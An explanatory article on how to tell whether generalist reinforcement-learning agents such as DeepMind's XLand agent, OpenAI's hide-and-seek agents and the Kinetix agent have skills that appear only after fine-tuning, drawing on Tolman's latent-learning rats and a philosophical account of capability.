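# Skills of generalist agents that show only after fine-tuning or under a new goal

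## What does it mean for an agent to have a skill it does not show?

A generalist agent is a single trained program meant to do many different tasks well. The same network might steer a simulated robot, play a video game and fetch an object on request. Researchers usually judge such an agent on tasks that were not in its training. Sometimes it fails a task at the first attempt but masters it after brief further training, or after someone states the goal differently. DeepMind reported this pattern in 2021 for its XLand agent, which had trained on a very large number of simulated games.

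If an agent fails a test but passes after further training, it may already have had a skill that the first test missed, or the training may have taught it something new. An assessor cannot tell which from the two scores alone.

### Policies, tasks and tests

An agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that takes in what the agent has observed so far and returns a probability for each available action. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many policies are goal-conditioned, which means they also take in a goal specification, an input that specifies what the agent should achieve. This can be a sentence, a logical formula, an image or a vector of numbers. A goal-conditioned policy is written π(a | o, g), the probability of action a given the observations o and the goal g.

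An agent acts in episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task from start to finish, such as a single game. During an episode the agent receives a reward, a number that measures success. For example, the reward might be 1 for every moment a ball lies next to a cube and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's weights to make actions that led to more reward more probable. Some agents learn by imitating recorded behaviour instead. An agent's score on a task is its average reward over many episodes, or the share of episodes in which it succeeds.

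Pre-training is the first and longest phase, in which the agent learns from a broad collection of tasks. Its developers leave some tasks, called held-out tasks, out of that collection and use them only for testing. In a zero-shot test, the agent attempts a held-out task with frozen (unchanged) weights and no prior practice or demonstration. Fine-tuning is further training of the weights on one particular task. A test after fine-tuning therefore measures a different policy from the one in the zero-shot test, because fine-tuning has already changed the weights using reward from that task.

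Experimenters can judge what the pre-training contributed by giving an untrained network of the same design the same round of training. Its score is the from-scratch baseline.

### The rats of 1930

Psychologists faced the problem of overlooked skills long before anyone trained a neural network on games. In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an experiment in which hungry rats ran a complex maze once a day while the experimenters recorded their errors. One group found food in the goal box on every trial, a second never found any, and a third found none until day 11.

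Errors in the always-fed group fell steadily over the days. The never-fed rats improved only a little, as Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent Learning* shows, and the late-fed rats were treated exactly like them for the first ten days. On day 12 the late-fed rats performed as well as the always-fed rats, and they continued to do so, according to the caption of Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Ormrod (2008) points out that they actually did better. The food was at the end of the maze, so a rat found it on day 11 only after finishing that day's run. The whole drop in errors therefore happened between one trial and the next, after a single reward.

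The comparison with the always-fed group makes this persuasive. On day 2, those rats had also eaten in the maze exactly once, but their errors had only begun to decline gradually. One meal helped far more when a rat had already wandered the maze for ten days, so the wandering must have contributed something that the error counts did not show. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout without food but did not use that knowledge until they had something to gain by it.

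Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is using it on a particular occasion. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a bilingual person who normally speaks one language. Someone listening to her on an ordinary day can't tell how well she speaks the other. The rats' error count before day 11 measured their performance and understated their competence.

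The experiment supports less than its reputation suggests. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found several persistent errors in how they present such work, including the claims that latent-learning experiments show unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, that behavioural theories could not account for the results, and that a "cognitive map" in the rat's head is the only explanation left. The modest improvement of the unfed rats gives some reason for caution, since getting out of the maze may itself be a weak reward. Another complication is that two of the three groups in the published comparison came from a different study that the same pair published that year. The data show that ten days of unfed exploration left the rats with something useful, and that one meal was enough to bring it out,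 but not what form it took.

The result also does not carry over directly to agents. On day 12 the rats ran the same maze they had explored since day 1, whereas a held-out task is by definition one the agent has not met. A hidden skill at a held-out task would have to come from experience on other tasks, which is a stronger claim than Tolman and Honzik needed. The food in their experiment may also have both given the rats a reason to hurry and taught them something. Fine-tuning on reward can likewise both bring out a skill the agent already has and teach it a new one.

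### A working definition

Elicitation is any attempt to bring out the best performance an agent is already equipped to give. It costs something, and the elicitation budget b states how much: the data, compute, attempts and expertise that the assessor may spend. Write S(0) for the zero-shot score and S(b) for the best score that the assessor finds within budget b. The elicitation gap is then

S(b) − S(0),

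and it has no meaning until someone states b. An agent may have a gap of nothing at one hour of fine-tuning and a large one at ten.

S(0), the untouched agent's score, is a lower bound on what the agent can be made to do. An assessor with any budget b can leave the agent unchanged, so S(b) is never below S(0). S(b) also never falls as b grows, because a larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does. S(b) is itself a lower bound, because it records the best result that somebody found, and a more ingenious assessor with the same resources might have found a better one.

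This holds for an agent's true average score. A measured score also depends on luck. An agent that fails all 20 test episodes may still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Luck can also inflate a score. An assessor who tries fifty variants and reports the best one's score on the same episodes used to choose it will overstate S(b), and needs to test that variant on fresh episodes to correct the estimate.

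Two recent definitions of capability for AI models start from this noise. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, and a single failed item as not enough for a diagnosis. That is sound advice about noise, but a stable pattern can still mislead, as it did with the unfed rats, which performed consistently poorly for ten days. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the probability that a model solves a given task within a compute budget. Below a very small bound ε, success counts as effectively impossible. Above a threshold δ, the model can solve the task reliably, and lucky guesses no longer explain its successes. S(0) is least informative between the two, where the model solves the task only occasionally. An agent that succeeds on average once in 200 episodes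 will show no success in about nine out of ten tests of 20 episodes, and in those tests it will look the same as an agent that cannot do the task.

So a low S(0) is weak evidence that an agent lacks a skill, and a high S(b) is weak evidence that it already had the skill, because fine-tuning may have taught it. Suppose an agent solves 4% of episodes zero-shot and 85% after two hours of fine-tuning. If an untrained network reaches 82% in the same two hours, the task is easy to learn, and the agent's improvement is no evidence of a hidden skill. If the untrained network stays at 5%, pre-training clearly contributed a great deal. But it may have contributed only steady movement and the ability to recognize objects, from which two hours of practice could quickly build a new skill. Further experiments are needed to distinguish this from fine-tuning that exposes a skill the agent already had.

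A latent skill is one that is absent from the agent's zero-shot score, S(0), but appears after a small, stated effort that did not itself teach the skill. An assessor can measure whether the skill is absent from S(0) and how much effort it took to bring out, but must always infer whether that effort taught it. Most of the disputes are about this inference.

It is easiest to infer that a network already had a skill when the skill appears without retraining. Park and colleagues trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, the one combination missing from the training set. For part of training the request failed, and the network tended to draw something closer to a class it had seen. But when the researchers altered the network's internal representations during that period, it drew small blue circles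 correctly. It could therefore combine size and colour before ordinary input could elicit that ability. These were toy generators of 32-by-32-pixel images, not agents, and the experimenters knew exactly which combination they were looking for. They present the idea that something similar holds for generative models in general as a hypothesis. Still, the experiment shows that a skill can be present in a network's weights but missing from its answers to ordinary requests, and the definition depends on this being possible.

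### Harding and Sharadin's account of capability

The definition relies on the idea of a skill that was "there" but leaves that idea unexplained. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have proposed an explanation for machine-learning models. They mainly have language models in mind, but their account is general.

They begin with the view, which most practitioners hold but usually don't state, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some conditions. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and how the program picks its output from the network's probabilities. On this view, a model can fail a test and still have the ability, because it might have succeeded under other conditions. But the view also counts coincidental success as ability. A model that has memorised the answers to an addition test succeeds reliably without showing that it can add,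 and so does a model whose user tells it to reply "57" whatever comes next and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition, borrowed from an old philosophical analysis on which a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. On their account, a model has an ability if there are some background conditions under which its output reliably succeeds across test questions when that output is best explained as directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying" for short, without making any claim about minds. They also offer a behavioural test for it. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and should stay the same when the change is irrelevant. If 23 is replaced by 24, a model that is adding gives a new answer, while one that is following the order to say "57" does not. The assessor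 discards every output that fails the test and measures how often the model succeeds on the rest.

For an agent in a simulated room, one test might be whether its path bends towards the target's new place when the target moves, but stays the same when the walls are repainted. Harding and Sharadin leave open what the right test would be for systems trained by reinforcement learning.

They identify a model by its architecture and weights, so fine-tuning produces a second model, whose success is at best indirect evidence about the first. The evidence is stronger when the fine-tuning takes less compute relative to the original training. They suggest that the compute needed might measure how hard an ability is to elicit. The quantity b plays a similar role above.

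The most serious objection concerns models that never try, and Harding and Sharadin raise a version of it against themselves. Safety training could be so thorough that no prompt would get a model to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so on their account the model has the ability, although most people would say that the training had removed it. The problem is worse for an agent that fails a held-out task by wandering. None of its behaviour is directed at the goal, so the assessor discards all of it and has nothing left to score. If the conditional is only about what the agent actually does, it is trivially true of this agent, and equally true of an untrained network. If it is about what the agent would do if it tried, somebody has to get it to try, and if that takes fine-tuning, the agent being tested is already a different model.

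Harding and Sharadin can exclude the untrained network, because they require that some action be practically open to the model which, if tried, would normally accomplish the task. They measure how open an action is by the probability that the model takes it, and an untrained network has a negligible chance of stumbling on a long and correct sequence of moves. But this measure also makes ability a matter of degree, with a cut-off that somebody has to choose, much like the thresholds ε and δ. For generalist agents, the account is therefore most useful for weeding out accidental successes. When an agent fails without making any recognisable attempt, whether it counts as having the skill still depends on how much effort an assessor may spend to get it to attempt the task, and on what that effort adds to the agent.

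## What did fine-tuning show about the XLand agent?

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) gave a finished generalist agent about half an hour of extra training on one task at a time. Its average reward on those tasks roughly doubled, and it began to succeed consistently on one task where it had never scored before.

### Tasks in XLand

XLand is a simulated three-dimensional space. A task there is a combination of a world, a game and the other players.

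The world consists of terrain, with floors at several heights joined by ramps, and the starting positions of the players and of movable objects such as cubes, spheres and pyramids. Software generates the worlds, and a 9 by 9 grid of tiles allows more than 10^16 layouts. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds. The other removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to where it started.

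The game gives every player a goal, written as a logical formula. The formula is built from simple statements that one thing is near another, a player is holding an object, a player can see something, or something is on a floor of a certain colour. It can negate these statements and join them with "and" and "or". For example, a player could meet one such goal either by holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or by keeping its opponent in view.

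The player earns a reward of 1 at every timestep when its formula is true and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 900 timesteps, or two minutes at normal speed, so no player can earn more than 900. A reward of 450 means the formula was true for half the episode.

The co-players are other policies with goals of their own. The agent receives a small colour picture from its own viewpoint, readings about its movement and whatever it is holding, and its own goal. Its policy does not receive the co-players' goals or the reward, so the agent has to work out from the picture whether it has succeeded. Reward therefore can't influence what the agent does in a zero-shot test.

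### Five generations of training

Stooke and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning on tasks that software generated during training. The software kept a task only if the agent did not already do well on it too often, the agent usually did better than a player moving at random, and the random player did badly. These checks removed tasks that were too easy for the agent and tasks on which it was making no progress.

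Many agents trained side by side. Population-based training periodically replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one and slightly changed the copy's training settings, including the thresholds in the three checks. At the end of each generation, the best agent became a teacher, and the next generation's agents started by partly imitating it.

The researchers trained five generations of agents. They rewarded agents in the first two for reaching a goal and then for undoing what they had just achieved, which taught them to explore. The last three generations trained on the ordinary reward. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), a summary for general readers, each agent in the final generation took 200 billion steps across 3.4 million tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. At the paper's rate of 50,000 steps a second, that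 is about 46 days of continuous training.

The final agent earned at least some reward on 95% of a large set of generated held-out tasks. The researchers examined the rest and concluded that a human could not have solved them either. Earning some reward is a low bar, however, since reward on a single timestep is enough.

### The hand-authored tasks

The team also designed 42 tasks by hand and kept them all out of training. They include versions of hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill, and physical puzzles such as keeping a ball from rolling down a slope. Several involve situations that the software could produce only very rarely or not at all.

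The final agent averaged 585 on these tasks zero-shot, 65% of the ceiling, and never scored on six of them. In three of the six (Make Follow Easy, Make Follow Hard and Sheep Herder), the agent has to get another player to go somewhere. In the other three (Find Cube With Teaser, Tool Use Climb 1 and Tool Use Gap 2), it has to reach an object with no direct route to it.

The agent fails when a chasm separates it from its target and it has to lay an object across as a bridge. Instead, it walks into the chasm and can't get out. This is plausibly because no training world contained a pit like this, so the agent had never faced consequences for falling in. It did earn some reward on a version with a narrower gap.

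In one test world, the target stood on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it, which could not happen in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the ledge, froze the slab with its gadget and walked up it. But it failed when a task needed several ramps to climb several floors.

### Half an hour on a single task

Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned this final agent for another 100 million steps on individual hand-authored tasks. They did not use population-based training or generated tasks, and they did not tune the training settings. Each run took about 30 minutes. For comparison, they trained a network from scratch for the same number of steps.

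The paper reports the results as shares of the 900-point maximum. The table also gives these shares in points and as the length of time the goal held.

| Agent | Share of 900 | Average reward | Time with goal met, per two-minute episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 9% | 81 | 11 seconds |
| Zero-shot | 39% | 351 | 47 seconds |
| Fine-tuned | 77% | 693 | 92 seconds |

Fine-tuning raised the agent's reward on every task tested. The elicitation gap is 342 points, with a budget of 100 million steps and the task's own reward. Nobody tuned the settings, and doing so might have revealed a larger gap within the same budget.

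All three percentages understate how close the agents came to the best possible play, because even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects. If that took 20 seconds on some task, the maximum reward there would be 750, and a score of 693 would be 92% of it. The researchers therefore say that learning from scratch reaches "at least" 9% of the optimum.

The network trained from scratch earned nothing on most of the tasks. To average 81 overall, it must have earned more than 162 per episode, on average, on the tasks where it did score. DeepMind claims in its summary that agents trained from scratch "cannot learn these tasks at all", which goes further than the paper's figures.

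This comparison is good evidence that pre-training mattered, but the new network was a weak baseline. An untrained network has to learn to interpret pictures, walk and pick things up before it can reach most of these goals. Elsewhere in the paper, Stooke and colleagues show that a new agent trained with generated tasks and the exploration reward of the early generations needed 16 billion steps, 160 times the fine-tuning budget, to earn any reward on 84% of the test tasks. Without these aids, it learned nothing useful. So much of the pre-trained agent's advantage might come from general competence at seeing and moving.

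### Make Follow Easy

The researchers discuss only one task by name, Make Follow Easy. The agent earns reward whenever the other player is touching a red floor, and the other player's policy is to follow the agent. The solution is for the agent to go to the red floor so that the other player follows it there.

None of the movements is difficult, and the agent had trained on goals that required it to stand on a floor of a given colour. Yet in the zero-shot test it never led the other player to the target.

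Stooke and colleagues attribute this to a lack of "theory-of-mind", an understanding of what another player is trying to do. The agent does not receive the other player's goal, so it would have to move around and watch what happens to discover that the other player follows it, and it does not experiment this way.

Training probably gave the agent little incentive to get an opponent onto a particular floor. Doing so is usually impossible in XLand, and the generated test tasks that required it were among those where the agent scored zero. The three checks would have removed most tasks of this kind from training. If the other player stayed away from the floor, the agent would score nothing and the task would fail the second check. If the other player wandered onto the floor by itself, a random player would score about as well as the agent, and the task would also be rejected. The researchers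 do not report how many such tasks got through, so this is an inference from their rules.

After 30 minutes of fine-tuning, the agent consistently earned reward on Make Follow Easy. The researchers say it learned to coax the other player to the target floor.

That description may be too generous. The researchers attribute the agent's initial failure to not discovering how the other player behaves, but fine-tuning on one fixed task made that discovery unnecessary. A world in XLand starts from the same state every time, and the other player followed the agent in every episode of the fine-tuning. The agent only had to learn to go to the red floor in this task, and it could learn that directly from the reward.

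Two further tests would have helped show whether fine-tuning brought out an existing ability to lead others or taught the agent a new habit in one room. The fine-tuned agent could have tried Make Follow Hard, where the target floor is higher and smaller. It could also have been paired with a co-player that runs away, to see whether it still walked to the red floor and waited. The researchers report neither test, and the result fits both explanations.

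It is also unclear whether the agent always failed before fine-tuning or succeeded very rarely. Reinforcement learning can't improve on a score of zero until the agent earns some reward by chance, so during fine-tuning it must have led the other player onto the floor before it had learned to. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 episodes could easily score zero in a short test, but it would succeed more than 100 times over the full fine-tuning run even if it never improved. The researchers mark the task as one where the agent never reached a rewarding state, without saying how many episodes they watched.

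"Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" discusses no fine-tuning results for the gap tasks or the tasks with several ramps, which would have been harder tests. An agent that falls into a chasm stays there for the rest of the episode and earns nothing. To get its first reward, it would have to stop at the edge and happen to lay an object across, which is much less likely than crossing a red floor with a follower behind it. If fine-tuning on a wide gap worked quickly, that would suggest the agent was already close to being able to bridge it.

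### How brief was the training?

Half an hour of fine-tuning gives the agent months of play, because the simulator runs thousands of times faster than real time. At 900 steps per episode, 100 million steps come to about 111,000 episodes. At two minutes each, those episodes add up to roughly 3,700 hours, which would take a person about 15 months at eight hours a day.

However, the fine-tuning was very short compared with the agent's earlier training. It used only 0.05% as many steps as the final generation's 200 billion, and the share would be even smaller if the four earlier generations were counted. By Harding and Sharadin's standard of relative compute, the XLand result is strong evidence about the agent before fine-tuning.

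Per task, however, fine-tuning gave the agent far more practice than training had. The final generation spread its 200 billion steps over 3.4 million tasks, an average of about 59,000 steps, or 65 episodes, per task. Fine-tuning on one task lasted 111,000 episodes, about 1,700 times as many. With that much practice, an agent could well learn something new, especially when the world and the co-player stay the same throughout.

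Knowing when the agent improved would help settle how much of that practice mattered. Tolman and Honzik's rats improved after a single meal, which is a large part of why their result is persuasive. Stooke and colleagues discuss the agent's score only at the end of the full 100 million steps. If most of the gain came in the first few hundred episodes, the agent was probably close to the skill already. Gradual improvement over the whole half hour would look more like ordinary learning.

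### Where the 340% comes from

The paper gives the average improvement from fine-tuning as 340%, while a rise from 39% to 77% of the ceiling is a gain of only 97%. These figures can both be right if the researchers calculated the percentage gain on each task and then averaged those gains. They do not give their formula, but an invented example with two tasks shows that the numbers can fit.

| Invented task | Zero-shot reward | Fine-tuned reward | Gain |
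|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 603 | 654% |
| B | 622 | 783 | 26% |

The average reward across the two tasks rises from 351 to 693, as in the experiment, a gain of 97%. The average of the two percentages is 340%. Task A accounts for most of the second figure because its starting reward was so low.

The rise in points is a steadier measure of how much the agent improved than the average percentage gain, which is very sensitive to low starting scores. If the agent had started Task A with 10 points instead of 80 and finished with the same score, its gain on that task would have been 5,930% and the average of the two gains nearly 3,000%, although fine-tuning would have added only 70 more points than it did.

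The researchers list Make Follow Easy as a task where the agent scored zero before fine-tuning. A percentage gain can't be calculated from zero, so they must have left this task out of the 340% figure or treated it in some special way, and they don't say which. The figure may therefore leave out the one case where the agent went from never scoring to scoring reliably.

### Which tasks, and how many runs?

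Stooke and colleagues say only that they fine-tuned on "a number of tasks" from the hand-authored set. They give no rule for choosing them.

The tasks chosen for fine-tuning were not typical. The agent averaged 351 on them zero-shot, compared with 585 over all 42 tasks. The researchers may have picked tasks with room for improvement, which would be a sensible way to find out whether fine-tuning can help. But this means the gain was measured on tasks where the agent was doing relatively badly. Over all 42 tasks, the average could have risen by at most 54%, from 585 to the ceiling of 900.

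They also mention no repeated runs. The outcome of reinforcement learning can depend on chance, because an early lucky reward can shape all the learning that follows. This matters most on a task like Make Follow Easy, where learning can't begin until the agent first succeeds by accident. One run shows that the agent can learn the task in half an hour. That would still be true if nine more runs had failed, but an assessor would then judge very differently how easily fine-tuning brings out the skill.

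This kind of luck affects the overall result less. Every task improved, and the average rose by 342 points out of 900, which is unlikely to happen by chance across several separate runs. The gain on any single task is much less certain.

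## Do other agents trained on generated tasks show the same gap?

The XLand result comes from one agent at one company, and outsiders can't rerun the experiment because XLand's source code is unavailable, as *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) notes. The nearest evidence comes from agents trained in other simulated worlds with software-generated scenes. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents gained only a little from their earlier training when researchers fine-tuned them on new tasks. The Kinetix agent, which trained on random physics puzzles, gained a great deal on some tasks but learned more slowly than an untrained network on at least one.

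### Hide-and-seek as training

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each timestep, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 if any was visible, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Software changed the walls, the boxes and the number of players between episodes, but the game stayed the same.

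The agents learned to use objects even though they were not directly rewarded for it. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and the hiders soon learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the arena. Baker and colleagues counted six such strategies. The last two appeared only after about 380 million episodes, when seekers began to ride on top of boxes and hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

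Reward is a poor measure of progress in a game like this, because an agent that improves may get no more reward if its opponents improve too. Baker and colleagues therefore proposed testing what the agents had learned by measuring how fast they picked up separate tasks.

### The five tests

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" compares the hide-and-seek agent with two others on five single-player tests, designed with the same kinds of object and the same controls as the game. One is an untrained network. The other was pre-trained by count-based exploration, a form of intrinsic motivation that rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The reward was 0.1/√N for a situation counted N times, so it fell from 0.1 at the first visit to 0.01 at the hundredth.

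| Test | What the agent has to do | How the hide-and-seek agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes slide left or right behind walls, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploration agent |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both others |
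| Construction From Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final reward as the untrained network, but slightly slower to learn |

These are averages over three training runs, or six for Construction From Blueprint, where the results varied more. With so few runs, the ranking on any one test could easily change.

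The exploration agent provides a comparison missing from the XLand experiment, whose only baseline was a network that had never learned to see or move. After long exploration, an agent can already get around and may have pushed boxes, but it has had no reason to build a shelter. Any advantage over it must come from something more specific to hide-and-seek. The hide-and-seek agent had a small advantage on three tests, but the exploration agent did better on Object Counting.

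Two features of the design limit what the tests show about latent skills. Baker and colleagues randomized the weights of the network's final layer before training the agent on the tests. This removed the agent's learned way of turning perceptions into actions, so the experiment gives no zero-shot score or elicitation gap. It shows only whether pre-training made later learning faster or better. The researchers also did not fine-tune the agent for Object Counting. They froze its weights and trained a small classifier to read the answer from its memory, so this test measured what information the agent retained.

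### Did shelter-building carry over?

Shelter Construction is the most informative of the five because the hiders clearly could build shelters, having done so in game after game. Their training still gave them no advantage when they had to enclose a cylinder. In the XLand experiment, it was uncertain whether the agent had the relevant skill before fine-tuning.

Baker and colleagues conjecture that the agents' skills were "entangled", meaning that the network had learned shelter-building in a way too closely tied to the rest of hide-and-seek for fine-tuning to reuse it easily. They also conjecture that on the tests where pre-training did help, the agent reused features it had learned, such as ways of representing objects and remembering places.

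Another of their experiments supports part of this. They fine-tuned copies of the agent from each of the six stages of training. On Lock and Return, copies from later stages did steadily better, and the copy from the last stage scored 20% higher than the one from the first. On the two building tests, the stage made little difference. A copy that had learned only to chase and run away did about as well as copies that had learned to use boxes and ramps. So experience of building probably contributed little to the small advantage on Construction From Blueprint.

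Baker and colleagues also fine-tuned several exploration agents that differed in which details of a situation counted as new. The agents that had become better at handling objects did better on Shelter Construction and the two locking tests. Skill with boxes gained by exploring can evidently help with the shelter task, which makes it more puzzling that hide-and-seek gave no advantage there. Resetting the final layer might be part of the reason, but Baker and colleagues do not report a run that kept that layer.

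On Object Counting, the copy from the first stage did far better than all the later ones and both comparison agents. More training had removed information that the network once held, which an assessor who tests only the finished agent would miss.

### Kinetix

Kinetix is a two-dimensional physics simulator. In each level, the agent controls motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one, which gives a reward of 1. If the green shape touches a red one, the episode ends with a reward of −1. The agent also gets a small reward whenever the green and blue shapes move closer together and a small penalty whenever they move apart. The goal is the same in every level, so the agent doesn't need to be told what it is, but the levels range from walking robots to pinball tables.

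Matthews and colleagues trained their general agent for 5 billion steps on random medium-sized levels. Most random levels are trivial or impossible, so their software regularly sampled 12,288 levels, measured the agent's success rate p on each and kept the 1,024 with the highest p(1 − p). This quantity is zero when the agent always or never succeeds and greatest when it succeeds half the time. The filter serves much the same purpose as the checks in XLand.

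The test set was 74 hand-made levels kept out of training. Agents trained on small random levels could solve most of the small hand-made ones zero-shot. Agents trained on medium levels solved some of the medium ones, and progress on large levels was slow and uneven.

For the fine-tuning experiment, Matthews and colleagues took the agent trained on medium levels and trained a separate copy on each large hand-made level. They also trained a new network from scratch on each. Averaged over all the large levels, fine-tuning beat training from scratch. This result is easier to interpret than the XLand one because it covers the whole set of levels, while the XLand result came from an unexplained choice of tasks. They show the averages as learning curves and do not state a final percentage in the text, so there is no exact figure to compare with XLand's.

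The paper discusses a few levels individually, with five runs for each. Two are hard versions of Hopper and Walker, well-known simulated robots with one and two legs, respectively. The pre-trained agent could not solve either level zero-shot. After fine-tuning, it completed both competently, while networks trained from scratch could not do so consistently. The word "consistently" suggests that the networks trained from scratch sometimes made progress and that much of the difference was in reliability.

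The agent probably could not walk before fine-tuning. Medium levels contain at most two joints and large ones at most six. The original Hopper has three motorised joints and the original Walker has six, so if the Kinetix versions keep them, the agent had never controlled a body like either one. It had learned something about moving simpler bodies, though. In a separate test, Matthews and colleagues placed a target out of reach above various machines and measured whether the agent moved each machine underneath it. The agent did this very well with a car and a thruster-driven body, less well with a snake, and only somewhat with randomly assembled bodies. Fine-tuning on Walker probably built on that general ability and taught the agent to coordinate the legs.

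On a level called Thruster-Large-Obstacles, the fine-tuned agent learned more slowly than the network trained from scratch. The researchers report no experiment to explain why. One guess is that the agent had to unlearn habits that worked on the random levels.

### A car that has to reverse

The best evidence in Kinetix that fine-tuning can draw on something the agent already has comes from a level called Car-Ramp. A car has to jump a gap to reach its target, and it must first drive away from the target to get a run-up. The agent is rewarded for closing the distance to the target, so it loses a little reward with every step away.

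On one level, a network trained from scratch for 1 billion steps never reached the target. A general agent that had trained on large random levels, but never on this one, reached the target zero-shot about 5% of the time. It did so reliably after a small amount of fine-tuning.

Here, unlike in XLand's Make Follow Easy, the researchers report the agent's success rate before fine-tuning, which was 5%. That gave fine-tuning plenty of successes to reinforce, but a 20-episode test would still have about a 36% chance of showing no successes.

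Car-Ramp does not strictly meet the definition of a latent skill, because the agent's zero-shot score was above zero. Fine-tuning made the agent do regularly what it already did occasionally. The failure to learn the level from scratch in a billion steps is also weaker evidence than it may seem. A new network probably learns early on to drive straight at the target, because that earns reward immediately, and then rarely tries reversing. The baseline shows that a new network easily gets stuck on this level, but it does not measure how much driving skill the general agent had.

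Matthews and colleagues stress that such cases are exceptional. They found that pre-training made the difference between failure and success on 2 of the 74 hand-made levels. The Car-Ramp result also comes from a single pre-trained agent, and another might not have started from the same 5%.

### A later experiment in a version of XLand

XLand-MiniGrid is a free, much simplified version of XLand set on a flat grid. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, used it to pre-train agents that set their own goals. In his default version, a goal was a particular count of each kind of object on the grid, which the agent reached by making objects interact. He then tested the agents on generated tasks from a held-out set of 100,000 combinations of goals, rules and starting objects. Some tasks required the agent to trigger one or two rules before the goal became possible,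 and some contained rules that led to dead ends.

Pappalardo chose training goals by how well the agent did on them after several episodes of practice. XLand and Kinetix chose tasks by how well the agent did when they were selected, so they could discard a task that it would have mastered with a little more experience. His method kept such tasks and dropped the ones that became easy after practice. A second policy searched for goals that were hard by this measure, and another network predicted their difficulty so that the agent did not have to attempt every one.

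The resulting agents did better than untrained networks both zero-shot and after longer fine-tuning. They also beat agents pre-trained with DIAYN, which rewards an agent for developing behaviours that are easy to tell apart. This agrees with the XLand result that broad pre-training gives fine-tuning a better starting point.

Faster learning during fine-tuning does not show that the agents already had the skills that the held-out tasks required. Pappalardo gave his agent no goal specification, so it had to explore until it could learn from a reward what to do, and he trained it to explore well. An agent that finds its first reward sooner will learn faster during fine-tuning even if it knows nothing else about the task. Better exploration could also explain some of the gains in XLand and Kinetix.

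### Why did fine-tuning help more in Kinetix than in hide-and-seek?

Baker and colleagues' standard agent needed 31.7 billion steps just to reach the fourth of its six strategies, over six times as many as the Kinetix agent had in total, so the amount of pre-training is not the explanation.

The contrast may be partly due to how easily an untrained network could learn the tests. All four hide-and-seek tests that involved acting gave frequent feedback. In Lock and Return, for example, the agent earned a reward for each step towards the box. An untrained network could therefore learn quickly, and on Shelter Construction it eventually did as well as the pre-trained agent, which left little for pre-training to add. In Kinetix, the biggest gains came on levels where networks trained from scratch did poorly.

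The tests also departed from training in different ways. The Kinetix agent faced larger levels and unfamiliar bodies but always had the same goal. The hide-and-seek agent handled familiar boxes but no longer had to hide or seek, and in Construction From Blueprint it had to learn to interpret marked sites that did not exist in the game. A new goal may be harder to adapt to than a new body, but neither group tested this by varying one while holding the other fixed.

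The networks' broad architecture is a less likely explanation, because both take in a scene as a set of objects and use attention to relate the objects to one another. When Matthews and colleagues gave their network one flat list of numbers instead, its zero-shot scores fell significantly, but they do not report whether fine-tuning also became less effective.

The most obvious difference is breadth. Hide-and-seek varies the furniture within one game, while Kinetix offers tens of millions of different puzzles. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of breadth directly in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*. They built a grid world called Banyan, in which an agent combines and transforms objects to make a requested item. The agent can see which item to make but not its recipe. The researchers can separately vary the number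 of room layouts, the objects used and the shapes of the recipes.

They trained an agent on one collection of tasks, moved it to a collection of new ones and measured

Δ = S_start(new) − S_end(old),

the success rate at the start of the new collection minus the rate at the end of the old one. An agent that falls from 80% to 30% has a Δ of −0.5. As they added variety to the first collection, Δ rose towards zero, which means that the agent began the new tasks nearly as well as it had finished the old ones. This held even for new recipe shapes, where the agent has to carry out the steps in a different order.

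Further learning showed the opposite pattern. Seth and colleagues trained agents on ten collections in succession. When each collection had 16 layouts and 16 recipe shapes, success at the end of a collection rose from about 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With 256 layouts and 256 recipe shapes, it rose only from 79% on the third to 81% on the tenth. Larger networks, a transformer and three methods designed for continual learning did not remove this plateau. The researchers found the same pattern with random Kinetix levels.

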